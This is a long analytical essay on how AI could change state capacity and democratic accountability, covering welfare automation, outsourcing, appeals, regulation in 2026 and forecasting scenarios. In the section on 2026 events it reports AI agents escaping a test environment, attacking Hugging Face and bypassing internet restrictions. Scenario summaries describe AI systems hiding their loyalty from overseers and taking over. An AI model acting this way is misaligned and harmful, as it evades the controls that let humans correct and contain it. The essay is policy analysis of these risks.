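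The law limits what agencies may automate or charge for. Germany allows fully automated administrative decisions only where a statute permits them and officials would have no discretion. Many countries forbid fees for welfare applications. Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments find out now, before a surge, which responses are lawful. Some of these rules are outdated, but others are the protections that Robodebt's victims needed.

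Agencies also need staff who can recognise a bad answer. Bullock and colleagues expect that more capable AI would turn many officials into supervisors of AI agents. People usually learn to judge difficult cases by handling easy ones, so an agency that automates all the easy cases may, in ten years, have nobody qualified to supervise. It could rotate trainees through ordinary casework, though this would reduce the savings.

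Liability is also unsettled. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, concludes that UK law is patchy and leaves some people without redress. It also says that AI developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. A small council can't inspect how a company trained its model, so it may have to choose between accepting a risk it can't judge and not using the tool.

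Finally, a few suppliers provide most of the leading models. The Department for Transport's consultation tool runs on Google's platform and uses its Gemini models. If Google raised its prices or withdrew a model, the department would have to test a replacement before trusting it. Agencies can also lose access to a model for political reasons. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to lift its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Agencies that had built their work around those models had to plan for a switch.

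Governments can reduce this dependence by keeping their own data, test questions and written procedures, so that they can change models without starting again. Open software also helps. For example, São Paulo's platform for public budget proposals uses a free system that Madrid's city council created. But a city that owns its platform still depends on a supplier if it rents the model.

### When private firms do the state's work

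Private companies face fewer of these obstacles, and the economist Samuel Hammond thinks this could shift power away from governments. His argument in *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) is based on Ronald Coase's theory of why firms exist. Buying from outsiders involves transaction costs, such as finding a supplier, agreeing on terms and checking the work. When these are high, an organisation does the job itself. Hammond argues that governments took on many tasks for the same reason, so lower transaction costs could remove the need for governments to do some of them.

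By lowering the costs of contracting and supervision, AI can favour either outsourcing work or keeping it in government. Suppose a city can inspect a building for $100, plus $20 to supervise its inspector. A contractor charges $90, but writing and policing the contract costs another $40, so the city does the work itself for $120 rather than paying $130. If AI cuts the contract cost to $20, the contractor becomes cheaper, at $110. But if AI also cuts the cost of supervising the city's inspector to $5, the city can do the work for $105 and keeps it.

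Hammond also expects governments to lose ground because companies adopt AI faster and because constitutions restrict governments more than they restrict companies. If AI could reliably detect lies, for instance, the US Constitution would still protect defendants from having to incriminate themselves, but an employer could secretly analyse a recording of someone's face. In the first part of his essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond suggests that more shared spaces could come to work like airports, where people accept surveillance as a condition of entry.

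He cites some historical evidence against his own view. Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso studied how railways and the telegraph spread across the United States between 1817 and 1905. The federal bureaucracy grew as it became easier for politicians to monitor distant officials. This shows that easier monitoring can enlarge a government, though the comparison isn't exact, because the state was small then and had obvious room to expand.

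Private systems can also be overwhelmed, and may then need the state's help. The delivery company DoorDash required its couriers to take disputes to private arbitration instead of court. When thousands did so at once, the company refused to pay fees of about $9.5 million. The couriers had to go to court to get arbitration, and in February 2020 a federal judge ordered DoorDash to arbitrate 5,010 claims.

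The way a government pays a private provider can distort the provider's decisions. In January 2026 Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, began a trial in six states in which companies use AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent. A clinician must make any decision to refuse treatment, but that clinician works for the company.

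Leaving services to the market may also leave some people out. In an interview with Forethought, Hammond discussed the United Arab Emirates as a preview of government in an age of abundance, and the interviewer pointed out that conditions there are probably very different for guest workers. A private court or security service can likewise serve its paying members well and have no obligation to anyone else. In terms of the narrow corridor, the state could become weaker without most people becoming freer.

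### Whether people can still contest a decision

Citizens keep control over the capacity that machines add to government only if they can find out why a machine decided against them, have someone change the decision and know who is responsible. This applies whether a public agency or a contractor runs the machine. Bullock and colleagues similarly treat transparency, accountability and responsiveness as essential alongside speed and cost.

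A language model can justify a decision with a plausible reason that played no part in it, so a fluent explanation is not enough. Researchers can't yet fully trace how large models reach their answers. But an agency can still require each decision to rest on stated facts and a published rule, so that another official could check it without knowing how the model works. If every Robodebt letter had said that the agency assumed the recipient's earnings were steady all year, many recipients would have seen the mistake immediately.

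Governments need enough staff to review appeals properly. *Exploring AI Capabilities in Participatory Budgeting within Smart Cities* (Sousa, da Silva and colleagues, 2025) studied São Paulo's programme for letting residents propose public works. In 2025 local councils filed 217 appeals against findings that a project was not feasible, and officials revised 18% of the decisions. The responsible office had only seven staff, too few to study every appeal properly before the deadline, so they may have missed other mistakes. Better-organised councils filed 73% of the appeals. AI could help the other councils write appeals, but the seven officials would then have more to read.

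Appeals must also be able to change the rule, not just the individual result. Carney's decision helped one claimant while the agency kept applying the same method to everyone else. Governments could require an agency that loses on a point of law to publish the ruling and either appeal it or stop using the method.

Sousa and colleagues insist that public managers remain responsible for what automated systems decide. To exercise that responsibility, the named official needs the authority to switch the system off and a way to learn about mistakes that nobody reports. If a system makes 10,000 decisions a month and 2% are wrong, it makes 200 errors. If one in ten of the people affected appeals, the official hears about only 20. If experienced staff decided 500 randomly chosen cases again, they would find about ten errors, which puts the error rate at about 2%, ten times the rate estimated from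 appeals.

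## The argument that existing institutions will prevent a catastrophe

Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal harmed hundreds of thousands of people, but both governments eventually had to stop. Many people expect AI's wider effects on democracy to go the same way, with real damage followed by a correction. In its strongest form, this argument has four premises:

1. AI spreads through society slowly, because organisations and laws take years to change.
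2. Its harms become visible while they are still small.
3. Institutions then have both the means and the motive to respond.
4. They can reverse the early harms.

If all four hold, citizens are very unlikely to lose control of their rulers permanently, even if machines eventually do most cognitive labour. Governments only have to correct mistakes faster than new ones arise. The argument doesn't require AI to stay weak or governments to plan ahead wisely.

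### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the best-known version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

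New AI models can appear every few months, but people still have to build products around them, and organisations have to change how they work. Electricity had little measurable effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

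Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. They reviewed about 50 cases in which software was used to make decisions about people by predicting, for example, whether a defendant would commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. A more complex tool, which the company Epic built to predict sepsis, looked accurate in tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in tests it was often repeating the doctor's diagnosis.

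People who make this argument also expect regulators to respond when something goes wrong. In the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within minutes. Automated trading probably played a part. Regulators then introduced new circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too fast.

However, Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that present institutions are good enough. They count democratic backsliding, mass surveillance and concentrated power among the risks. They want governments to build resilience before harm occurs by protecting the free press, hiring technical experts, requiring companies to report incidents and shielding whistleblowers. They call their forecast a median outcome, give no probabilities and leave out military AI.

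In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan replied to the journalist Derek Thompson in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Thompson agreed that AI would affect jobs slowly, but he thought its dangers justified extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so slow adoption does little to protect a hospital with poor computer security. But they argue that limits on releases would delay the danger by only a few months, because models that anyone can download are not far behind the leading ones. They say governments would then have to keep tightening the rules.

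They prefer resilience, which requires new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies. They describe American state capacity as "hobbled" by decades of added procedures and veto points. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both sides support, such as audits and transparency rules. They think institutions can cope if governments invest in them, but they doubt that the US government is doing so.

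### Cochrane's case against acting in advance

The economist John Cochrane would rely on competition, the rule of law and democracy, with institutions such as the media and universities finding and fixing problems as they occur. Reason's *AI, Society, and Democracy* quotes the conclusion of his essay "Just Relax", in which he responds to a passage by Acemoglu. Acemoglu had warned that disrupting complex social relations has unforeseen consequences, and that society should not leave entrepreneurs to safeguard its institutions. Cochrane agrees about the complexity but argues that if nobody can foresee the consequences, regulators can't prevent them.

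The history of encryption partly supports him. The US government once restricted the export of encryption software because criminals might use it, and investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online shopping and banking. Kapoor and Narayanan use the episode to show what society can lose when a government acts on predicted harm.

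Competition offers less protection against abuse by the state, because citizens can't switch to a rival police force the way customers can leave a bank whose chatbot they dislike. Uncertainty is also a reason to prepare, since nobody can be sure that an unforeseen harm will be reversible. Some preparation doesn't depend on forecasts. For example, an ombudsman with spare staff can handle a surge in complaints whatever caused it. Cochrane himself wants to strengthen institutions as well as trust them.

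### How quickly AI is spreading

AI adoption looks fast or slow depending on the measure. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The gap between using AI and gaining from it seems to have persisted. Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world* cites a 2026 McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, in which only 37% said AI was adding to their organisation's operating profit.

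The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, expects AI to start improving itself rapidly within two to ten years of 2025. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group's 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals formally deciding to adopt it. In another survey, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. About half of government employees in a third survey used it at least several times a week. These figures count people who use AI at all, so AI use could still take up only a small share of working hours.

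Who adopts AI matters more for democracy than how many people do. A person needs only a chatbot to file a lawsuit, but the court that receives it may need new rules, software and staff. Chinese police bought more facial recognition within a few months of unrest. The AI Futures Project is most concerned about AI companies, politicians and their staff, and armed forces. Any of these could adopt AI quickly while the average firm was still working out how to use the AI tools it had bought.

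Slow adoption still gives citizens some protection, because a ruler who wants to replace 10,000 officials needs systems that can do their work. In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that even artificial general intelligence does not promise a bureaucracy without people. But the protection is weaker when a ruler doesn't need accuracy. A secret police force, unlike a hospital, might use a tool that is wrong about most people, because arresting innocent people also frightens everyone else.

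The first premise is therefore roughly right about whole economies and the routine work of ministries, but much less reliable for the few organisations that could most easily shift power away from citizens.

### Harms that build up without an event

The Flash Crash was obvious to anyone watching a screen, but many of the changes described in earlier sections would not be. Suppose officials decide every case in a ministry, and each year software takes over 15% of the cases they still decide. After five years officials decide 44% of cases, and after ten years 20%. No single year brings a dramatic change, and the service may get faster every year, but by the end the ministry has lost most of the people who could have refused an unlawful order.

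The AI Futures Project compares AI to problems that earlier generations allowed to grow, such as the US federal debt, antibiotic resistance and expensive housing. These examples show that warnings can fail even when people see the problem. Alexander Fleming warned about resistance to penicillin in 1945, and the US government publishes its debt. People did too little because acting would have required immediate sacrifices for later benefits. The examples are therefore better evidence against the premise that institutions will have a motive to respond than against the premise that harms will be visible early.

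Existing institutions could fail to stop a slow loss of political control. No government publishes a measure of how easily its officials could refuse an order, so the loss could go unnoticed. The people best placed to fix the problem are often office-holders, who gain when fewer people can obstruct them.

The AI Futures Project also recalls a debate from early March 2020, when the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about Covid-19. Some people extrapolated from the virus's rapid growth, while others noted that most alarming trends fade and that the world rarely changes quickly. The first group was right, and delay was harmful because the growth was exponential. If 100 cases double every three days, there are about 100,000 a month later.

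One example can't show that extrapolation is usually right, and the project mentions the needless panic over Halley's Comet in 1910 as a counterexample. But it is right on the more modest point that being unsure about a danger is not a reason to treat it as zero. The pandemic also partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Governments responded late and many people died, but most democracies later gave up the emergency powers they had taken.

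### Whether AI weakens the institutions that should respond

Using AI may also make institutions worse at correcting its harms. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) call current AI systems "a death sentence" for civic institutions such as courts, universities and the press. They think the systems would destroy these institutions even if everyone used AI as its designers intended.

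Hartzog and Silbey describe three kinds of damage. Staff who hand tasks to AI lose their skills and have less to teach their successors. Automating decisions removes the points at which somebody might have questioned a rule. When an insurer uses software to deny a medical claim, for example, the patient may learn only that the treatment will cost more, and nobody has to explain why. Finally, people who deal mainly with machines get less practice at working with others who disagree with them.

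If they are right, the damage is hard to correct because it affects the people who would have to notice it. A newspaper that has replaced its junior reporters with AI, for example, will have fewer senior reporters in ten years.

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, responded to Hartzog and Silbey by asking what they were comparing AI's effects on institutions with. They describe how courts and universities are supposed to work, but many people deal with institutions that are already failing them. Someone who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help at all. In a review for Jotwell, the law professor Paul Horwitz finds Perlman's question somewhat beside the point, because he values their paper for its attention to how institutions work from the inside. But he notes that public trust in institutions and commitment to their rules were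 declining long before chatbots, so AI may be speeding up an existing decline.

The AI researcher Gary Marcus admires the paper but thinks its title claims too much. In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, he says the paper's argument applies to current approaches to AI, not to every kind that people might build.

The evidence for a "death sentence" is thin. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey in which office workers reported thinking less hard when they used generative AI, but these are self-reports and don't measure the effect on a whole institution. A footnote in their paper also describes universities successfully resisting commercial pressure. When commercial legal databases offered law schools discounts if they trained students on the companies' products, universities built free public databases instead.

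Their weaker claim, that automation can make an institution worse at noticing its own mistakes, is much more plausible. In the Robodebt case, for example, the agency had removed the staff checks that used to catch errors. Horwitz's point about earlier decline doesn't help the case for relying on institutions either. If courts and newspapers were already weak before AI arrived, they are less able to respond to it.

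### Losses of power that entrench themselves

Some harms are easy to reverse. For example, a government can refund an unlawful debt, even if it can't undo the years of worry the debt caused. A loss of power is harder to reverse, because people need power to get it back.

Suppose a government uses AI to weaken its opponents, and voters have a 50% chance of removing it at each election. The government then has about a 6% chance of surviving four elections. If each victory instead lets it halve the chance of removal, from 50% to 25%, then to 12.5% and about 6%, its chance of surviving all four rises to 31%. At the fifth election, voters have about a 3% chance of removing it. Most of the chance of removing such a government therefore comes in the first two elections, when the harm is also hardest to prove.

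Voting a government out may not undo everything it did. Polish voters removed the Law and Justice party from government in 2023, after it had spent eight years reshaping the courts. The new government struggled to reverse those changes, partly because the president could veto its laws and judges appointed under the disputed rules remained in office. Voters had still been able to change the government, so this was not catastrophic. But an administration that had also automated the police and the tax office might leave behind systems that its successor couldn't easily inspect or replace.

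AI could also make some reversals easier. If one update can corrupt the model that a whole ministry uses, a new government could repair it with one update, as long as it controlled the model and knew what was wrong with it. Such repairs therefore depend largely on whether courts and parliaments keep records of how these systems work and retain the authority to change them.

### Britain's late response to the factory

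The British industrial revolution is probably the best-known case of institutions catching up with a technology. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771. Parliament passed a law to protect child apprentices in 1802, but left enforcement to local magistrates, and most mills ignored it. An 1833 law created the first paid factory inspector posts, four for all of Britain. An 1847 law limited the working day of women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours.

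For much of this time, the state took the employers' side. Parliament banned workers from joining together to demand better pay in 1799 and 1800. In 1812, as textile workers known as Luddites were smashing machines that threatened their livelihoods, Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Wages grew much faster afterwards. Mint's *Why fears over an AI apocalypse could do India good* notes that new industries and greater wealth eventually came, but not every worker benefited.

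This history supports the view that societies can adapt to a very disruptive technology without collapsing. It also shows that adaptation can take 60 years or more, which is too long to help the children who work in the mills at the start. Modern democracies should be able to respond faster, because almost every adult can now vote and governments already have inspectors and statisticians.

British workers could also strike, because the new factories needed them in large numbers, and their unions and protests helped bring about reform. People who had lost that leverage would have to win similar reforms mostly through votes and courts.

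### Comparing the speed of law and AI

Laws often look hopelessly slow beside AI. Illinois's governor signed SB 315, an AI law, in July 2026, and its audits begin in 2028, about 18 months later. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, that delay covers four to five doublings. With four and a half, the length multiplies by

2^(18/4) ≈ 23

If the best model could complete a two-day job when the governor signed the law, its successors could complete a job of about nine working weeks by the time the audits began.

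This comparison can mislead. METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, and it relies heavily on software work that is easy to score. A model that can do tasks 23 times as long isn't 23 times as dangerous, and organisations won't use it 23 times as much. The trend could also slow. At the threefold yearly growth METR measured before 2024, task length would rise only about fivefold in 18 months.

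A law can also remain useful without doubling in strength. An auditor in 2028 can examine the models of 2028, just as a speed limit applies to cars designed after legislators set it. Companies that know an audit is coming may start preparing early. Counting from the governor's signature can also make legislators look faster than they were, because it leaves out the time they spent noticing the problem and negotiating the bill.

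It is more useful to compare the delay with how long a harm takes to become permanent. A court that takes 18 months to correct a wrongful tax bill has still corrected it. If a government uses AI to disable its opponents six months before an election, a remedy that arrives a year after the vote may be worthless.

### What governments and companies did in 2026

Events in 2026 were an early test of whether institutions detect problems, want to respond and can enforce their decisions. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their restricted environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI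 to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Detection therefore worked within days, although the victim went public before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI had a motive to respond because the attack was public and embarrassing, but no outside body could make it pause or decide when it should resume. The first pause didn't solve the problem. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

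The European Union has much stronger powers on paper. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose AI models and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion. But the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI in areas such as policing, welfare benefits and courts. Most were due in August 2026 but will now apply from December 2027, and some from August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The EU can act sooner against the companies that build models than against many of the public bodies that might use them to harm citizens.

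American states have acted ahead of Congress. California's law on the most advanced models took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. California requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic spends that much on computing in less than 15 minutes, at the rate Epoch AI estimates for the third quarter of 2026. A fine could still damage a company's reputation, and officials may learn things from the reports that they would otherwise miss.

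California's law is also an example of a rule about disasters that does not cover gradual harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A slow loss of citizens' control over their government would not qualify, however serious it became.

The White House had enough motive to act on AI, but not enough to impose binding rules. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

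The accord quickly produced deadlines. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then. If the companies meet these deadlines, they will have auditors about a year before the Illinois audits begin. But the deadlines are not legally binding, and each company chooses its own auditor.

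CNA reports that the internal controls are meant to stop models from gaining access to computer systems in unexpected ways. These controls address incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, but they would do little to stop a president from ordering an obedient model to select political opponents for tax audits. The administration overseeing the accord would be unlikely to object.

Companies and governments have continued to respond to visible dangers since October. Mint's *How to stop doomscrolling about AI* reports that Anthropic said it was delaying its next model to improve safety and security. In Britain, an apparently AI-aided cyberattack forced the work and pensions ministry offline. Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI could soon cause significant harm, and promised to make limits on AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

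Burnham's response suggests that a visible attack can quickly get a leader's attention, but a promise to raise a subject at international meetings is not an enforceable rule. He also said that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". A government that used perfectly obedient AI systems to silence its critics would meet that standard, so democracies also need rules about which people control the systems and who can remove those people.

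## What a five-year scenario would have to show

A detailed story about the future is often more convincing than a bare prediction, even though every added detail makes it less likely to come true. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although an invasion is only one of many things that could have caused a break.

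Stories about AI and democracy can mislead people in the same way, whether they end in dictatorship or in successful reform. A scenario that runs to the end of 2031 is useful for planning only if it includes:

1. a named country and its condition at the start
2. an end state that outsiders can measure
3. the people or organisations that act at each step, and their motives
4. quantities with dates
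5. the responses that courts, voters and others would try, and why these fail or succeed
6. observations that would prove the scenario wrong, preferably before its final year

A five-year scenario would have to end in something specific enough to check, such as a government spending a year defying a court order to seat the winners of an election. "AI weakens democracy" is too vague because it would fit almost any year's news. The scenario would also have to describe the country's starting point, since the country may already have been in decline before AI had much effect. And it would have to include people responding, for example by suing, resigning or voting differently. Otherwise it assumes that institutions fail instead of showing how.

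### How often democracies break down

Past breakdowns provide a starting estimate. *How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) identified 96 periods of serious decline in democracies between 1900 and 2019, defined as a loss of at least 0.10 on V-Dem's electoral democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1. A democracy that wasn't already declining had about a 2% chance of starting one of these declines in a given year. But of the 84 declines that had finished by 2019, 65 ended in the breakdown of democracy and 19, or 23%, stopped before that point.

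Since 1993, an average democracy has had about a 2.7% chance each year of starting to decline, or 13% over five years. Of the declines that started, 77% ended in breakdown, so the chance of starting a decline within five years that eventually ends in breakdown is about 10%. The chance of a breakdown within the five years is lower, because declines lasted almost five years on average and many of the new ones would end later.

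V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, with 44 countries becoming less democratic. Of those 44, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of the 28 (54%) have since broken down. That share could rise, because V-Dem identified the decline in eight of the 13 surviving democracies only in the past two years. The list leaves out countries whose decline has stopped, such as South Korea, which withstood its president's attempt to impose martial law in 2024.

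Democracies sometimes recover from breakdown. By V-Dem's classification, Bolivia, Mauritius and Zambia all lost democracy and quickly restored it, although Zambia lost it again in 2025. Catastrophic outcomes, in which citizens can't regain control by ordinary political means, have therefore been less common than breakdowns.

Rich and long-established democracies have a much better record. An analysis in Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public, found that no democracy had ever failed once its income exceeded $22,000 per person or it had survived for 65 years. Treisman's *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023) concludes that a democratic breakdown in the United States is extremely unlikely. An earlier draft, *Is democracy in danger?* (2021), put the American risk far below that of any democracy that has failed.

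Even if rich democracies have existed for a combined 1,000 years without a breakdown, the true risk of one could still be as high as 0.3% a year, or about 1.5% over five years, at the usual 95% level of confidence. It could be higher still, because many of those years come from the same few countries and so aren't independent tests. Inequality may also affect the risk. Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, note that studies of earlier breakdowns, many of them military coups, gave mixed evidence on whether inequality played a part, and ask whether it matters more in the present wave of erosion.

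Treisman also argues that the share of countries that are democracies is close to its all-time high, whereas Nord and colleagues say that democracy for the average person has fallen back to its 1978 level. Both can be right, because the second measure weights countries by population. The number of democracies has fallen only from 95 in 2016 to 87, but V-Dem no longer classes India as a democracy, and India's almost 1.5 billion people greatly affect the average.

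### Where the United States starts

The United States is now both a rich country with a long democratic history and one that V-Dem considers to be in serious decline, and these two groups of countries have very different records. Its score on the liberal democracy index, which covers civil liberties and checks on the government as well as the quality of elections, fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. The score for legislative checks on the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61, and the score for judicial checks fell from 0.90 to 0.84.

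Wealth probably won't protect American democracy now that it has begun to decline. Boese and colleagues found that strong courts and long experience of democracy made breakdown less likely even after a decline had begun, and the United States still has both. But few countries like it have gone into serious democratic decline, so past cases provide little direct evidence about what happens next.

Before considering AI, a careful forecaster could put the risk that American democracy breaks down by the end of 2031 at between about 1% and well over 10%. The lower figure comes from treating the country as a typical rich democracy, and the higher one from giving more weight to what has usually followed a serious decline. Even people who accept the lower figure can expect damage. *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited*, from Stanford's Europe Center, reports Treisman's view that breakdown is very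 unlikely but that the quality of American democracy could plausibly erode.

The next five years are especially informative for two reasons. First, V-Dem reassesses the quality of elections only in years when a country holds them, so its 2025 score still reflects the American elections of 2024. V-Dem will have to assess the 2026 midterms in its next report. Second, Nord and Lindberg (2025) found that acting within one electoral cycle, or four to six years, seems critical to reversing a democratic decline. V-Dem dates the start of the American decline to 2024, so that period would end between 2028 and 2030.

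Nord and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the president's concentration of power and Congress's failure to check him. Any scenario that starts in the United States has to show what AI would add to these causes. A further fall in the country's score would not be enough to show AI's effect, because the score could fall without AI.

### How the published scenarios compare

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems speed up AI research until they far exceed human ability by the end of 2027. It names the actors and gives them clear motives, above all the fear that China will catch up. It also includes numerical forecasts that people can check. One was that AI agents would score 65% on the original OSWorld test of computer tasks by mid-2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 passed that score in November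 2025, a few months late.

In early 2026 the project compared its forecasts with events and estimated that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, AI systems overtake the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take them 35 months, until about March 2028.

These checks test the technology much better than the politics. In the scenario, a leak causes a public outcry in October 2027, and the government puts officials on a committee that oversees the company. In one of the two endings that follow, AI systems take over and kill almost everyone. In the other, people stay in control of AI, but most of that power belongs to a small committee. The country still holds its 2028 presidential election, so checking only that formal institutions survive would not show whether voters could ever take power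 back from the committee.

The scenario from 80,000 Hours deals more directly with control of the state. In it, an American company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029, and the government responds by placing all US AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's computer systems. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue, and by 2035 Apex and one other company can steer almost every major decision.

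Some of these figures would be hard to reach. The federal government now raises about $5 trillion a year. Even if all other revenue fell by half, AI companies would have to pay more than $2.5 trillion a year to provide most of the total. At the current 21% tax rate on profits, they would need taxable profits of almost $12 trillion a year, well over a third of today's American economy. The economy also triples by 2035 in the scenario, which would require average growth of 20% a year if the growth began in 2029.

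Institutions do very little in this story. A president proposes to block a merger, the council's economic models predict disaster, and the proposal fails. Congress, the courts and the elections of 2028 and 2032 play no part. 80,000 Hours suggests elsewhere that elections might come too rarely to have much influence if AI progressed very quickly. This is a reasonable concern, but voters who had just lost their jobs would have a strong motive to elect different people in 2032.

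The AI systems in the story also hide their loyalty to Apex so well that outsiders can't detect it, and the news contains nothing alarming. The scenario could therefore be coming true without the public noticing. The tax figures would be public, though, and the scenario would look less likely if AI companies provided only a small share of tax revenue in 2032. 80,000 Hours presents the story as a stylised illustration, so even if it doesn't come true, the broader warning about concentrated power could still be right.

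Rudolf Laine, who co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, covers 2025 to 2040 in *A History of the Future*. Much of people's loss of economic power comes in the last of its three parts, which begins in 2030, so by the end of 2031 readers will be able to check its account of the technology much better than its account of politics.

Hammond's third essay on AI and Leviathan for the Foundation for American Innovation is older, so more of its claims can now be checked. He wrote it in September 2023 and divided the future into four-year periods.

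| Hammond's claim | Period | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI produces most online content | 2024–27 | Unclear, because there is no agreed measure of all online content |
| News media and Hollywood are the first to fight AI | 2024–27 | Largely right. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023, and Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in 2025 |
| AI agents leak onto the internet and infect computers | 2024–27 | Partly right. OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, but caused nothing like the 1988 Morris worm, his comparison |
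| Countries rush to nationalise computing infrastructure | 2024–27 | Wrong so far. Private companies own most of the largest AI data centres |
| The biggest models prove easy to control | 2028–31 | Not yet due, but the incidents of 2026 count against it |
| AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts | 2032–35 | Not yet due. Filings rose years earlier than this, but US federal courts have kept up so far |

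Hammond was good at predicting where pressure would appear, but the evidence doesn't yet support his claim that institutions will fail under it. He deliberately describes a future in which the US government hardly changes, so his scenario can't show whether reform would work. He expects to end up with a state so weak that private companies take over many of its functions, while the 80,000 Hours scenario ends with a council that controls almost everything. Faster AI progress alone would therefore not confirm either scenario.

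### A scenario of erosion

Two short scenarios for the United States illustrate a more testable version. Both start from the same figures, use hypothetical future values, and end on 31 December 2031.

The starting labour share is 58%, the more recent of the estimates that Boix cites. Work supplies roughly 67% of federal revenue. Payroll taxes raise about a third of the total and personal income tax about half, and wages make up around two-thirds of the income taxed under the personal income tax. The scenarios assume constant tax rates, so the labour share determines the share of revenue from work. The court backlog is an index of unfinished federal civil cases, with 2026 set at 100.

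In the erosion scenario, voters elect an opposition majority to the House of Representatives in November 2030. Throughout 2031, the government keeps that majority from taking control, in defiance of a Supreme Court order.

| Year | Labour share | Federal revenue from work | Court backlog | Legislative / judicial checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 58% | 67% | 100 | 0.61 / 0.84 |
| 2027 | 57% | 66% | 110 | 0.68 / 0.84 |
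| 2028 | 56% | 65% | 125 | 0.68 / 0.83 |
| 2029 | 54% | 63% | 145 | 0.55 / 0.78 |
| 2030 | 52% | 61% | 170 | 0.50 / 0.68 |
| 2031 | 50% | 60% | 200 | 0.30 / 0.45 |

In 2027 and 2028, understaffed agencies try to clear backlogs and cut costs by letting AI agents choose which taxpayers to audit and which grants to review. A House committee demands to see the rules the agents follow, but the suppliers claim that these are trade secrets. The dispute is still in court in January 2029, when a new president takes office with a friendly majority in both houses, and that majority drops the case.

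The president wants quick results and fears investigations, so he puts one White House office in charge of the selection rules. During 2030, audits and funding reviews fall heavily on opposition donors, local newspapers and county election offices. Some officials resign, but the agencies need so few people that the work continues. A newspaper sues, and a judge orders the government to release the rules. The government appeals, and the overloaded courts don't reach a final decision before the election.

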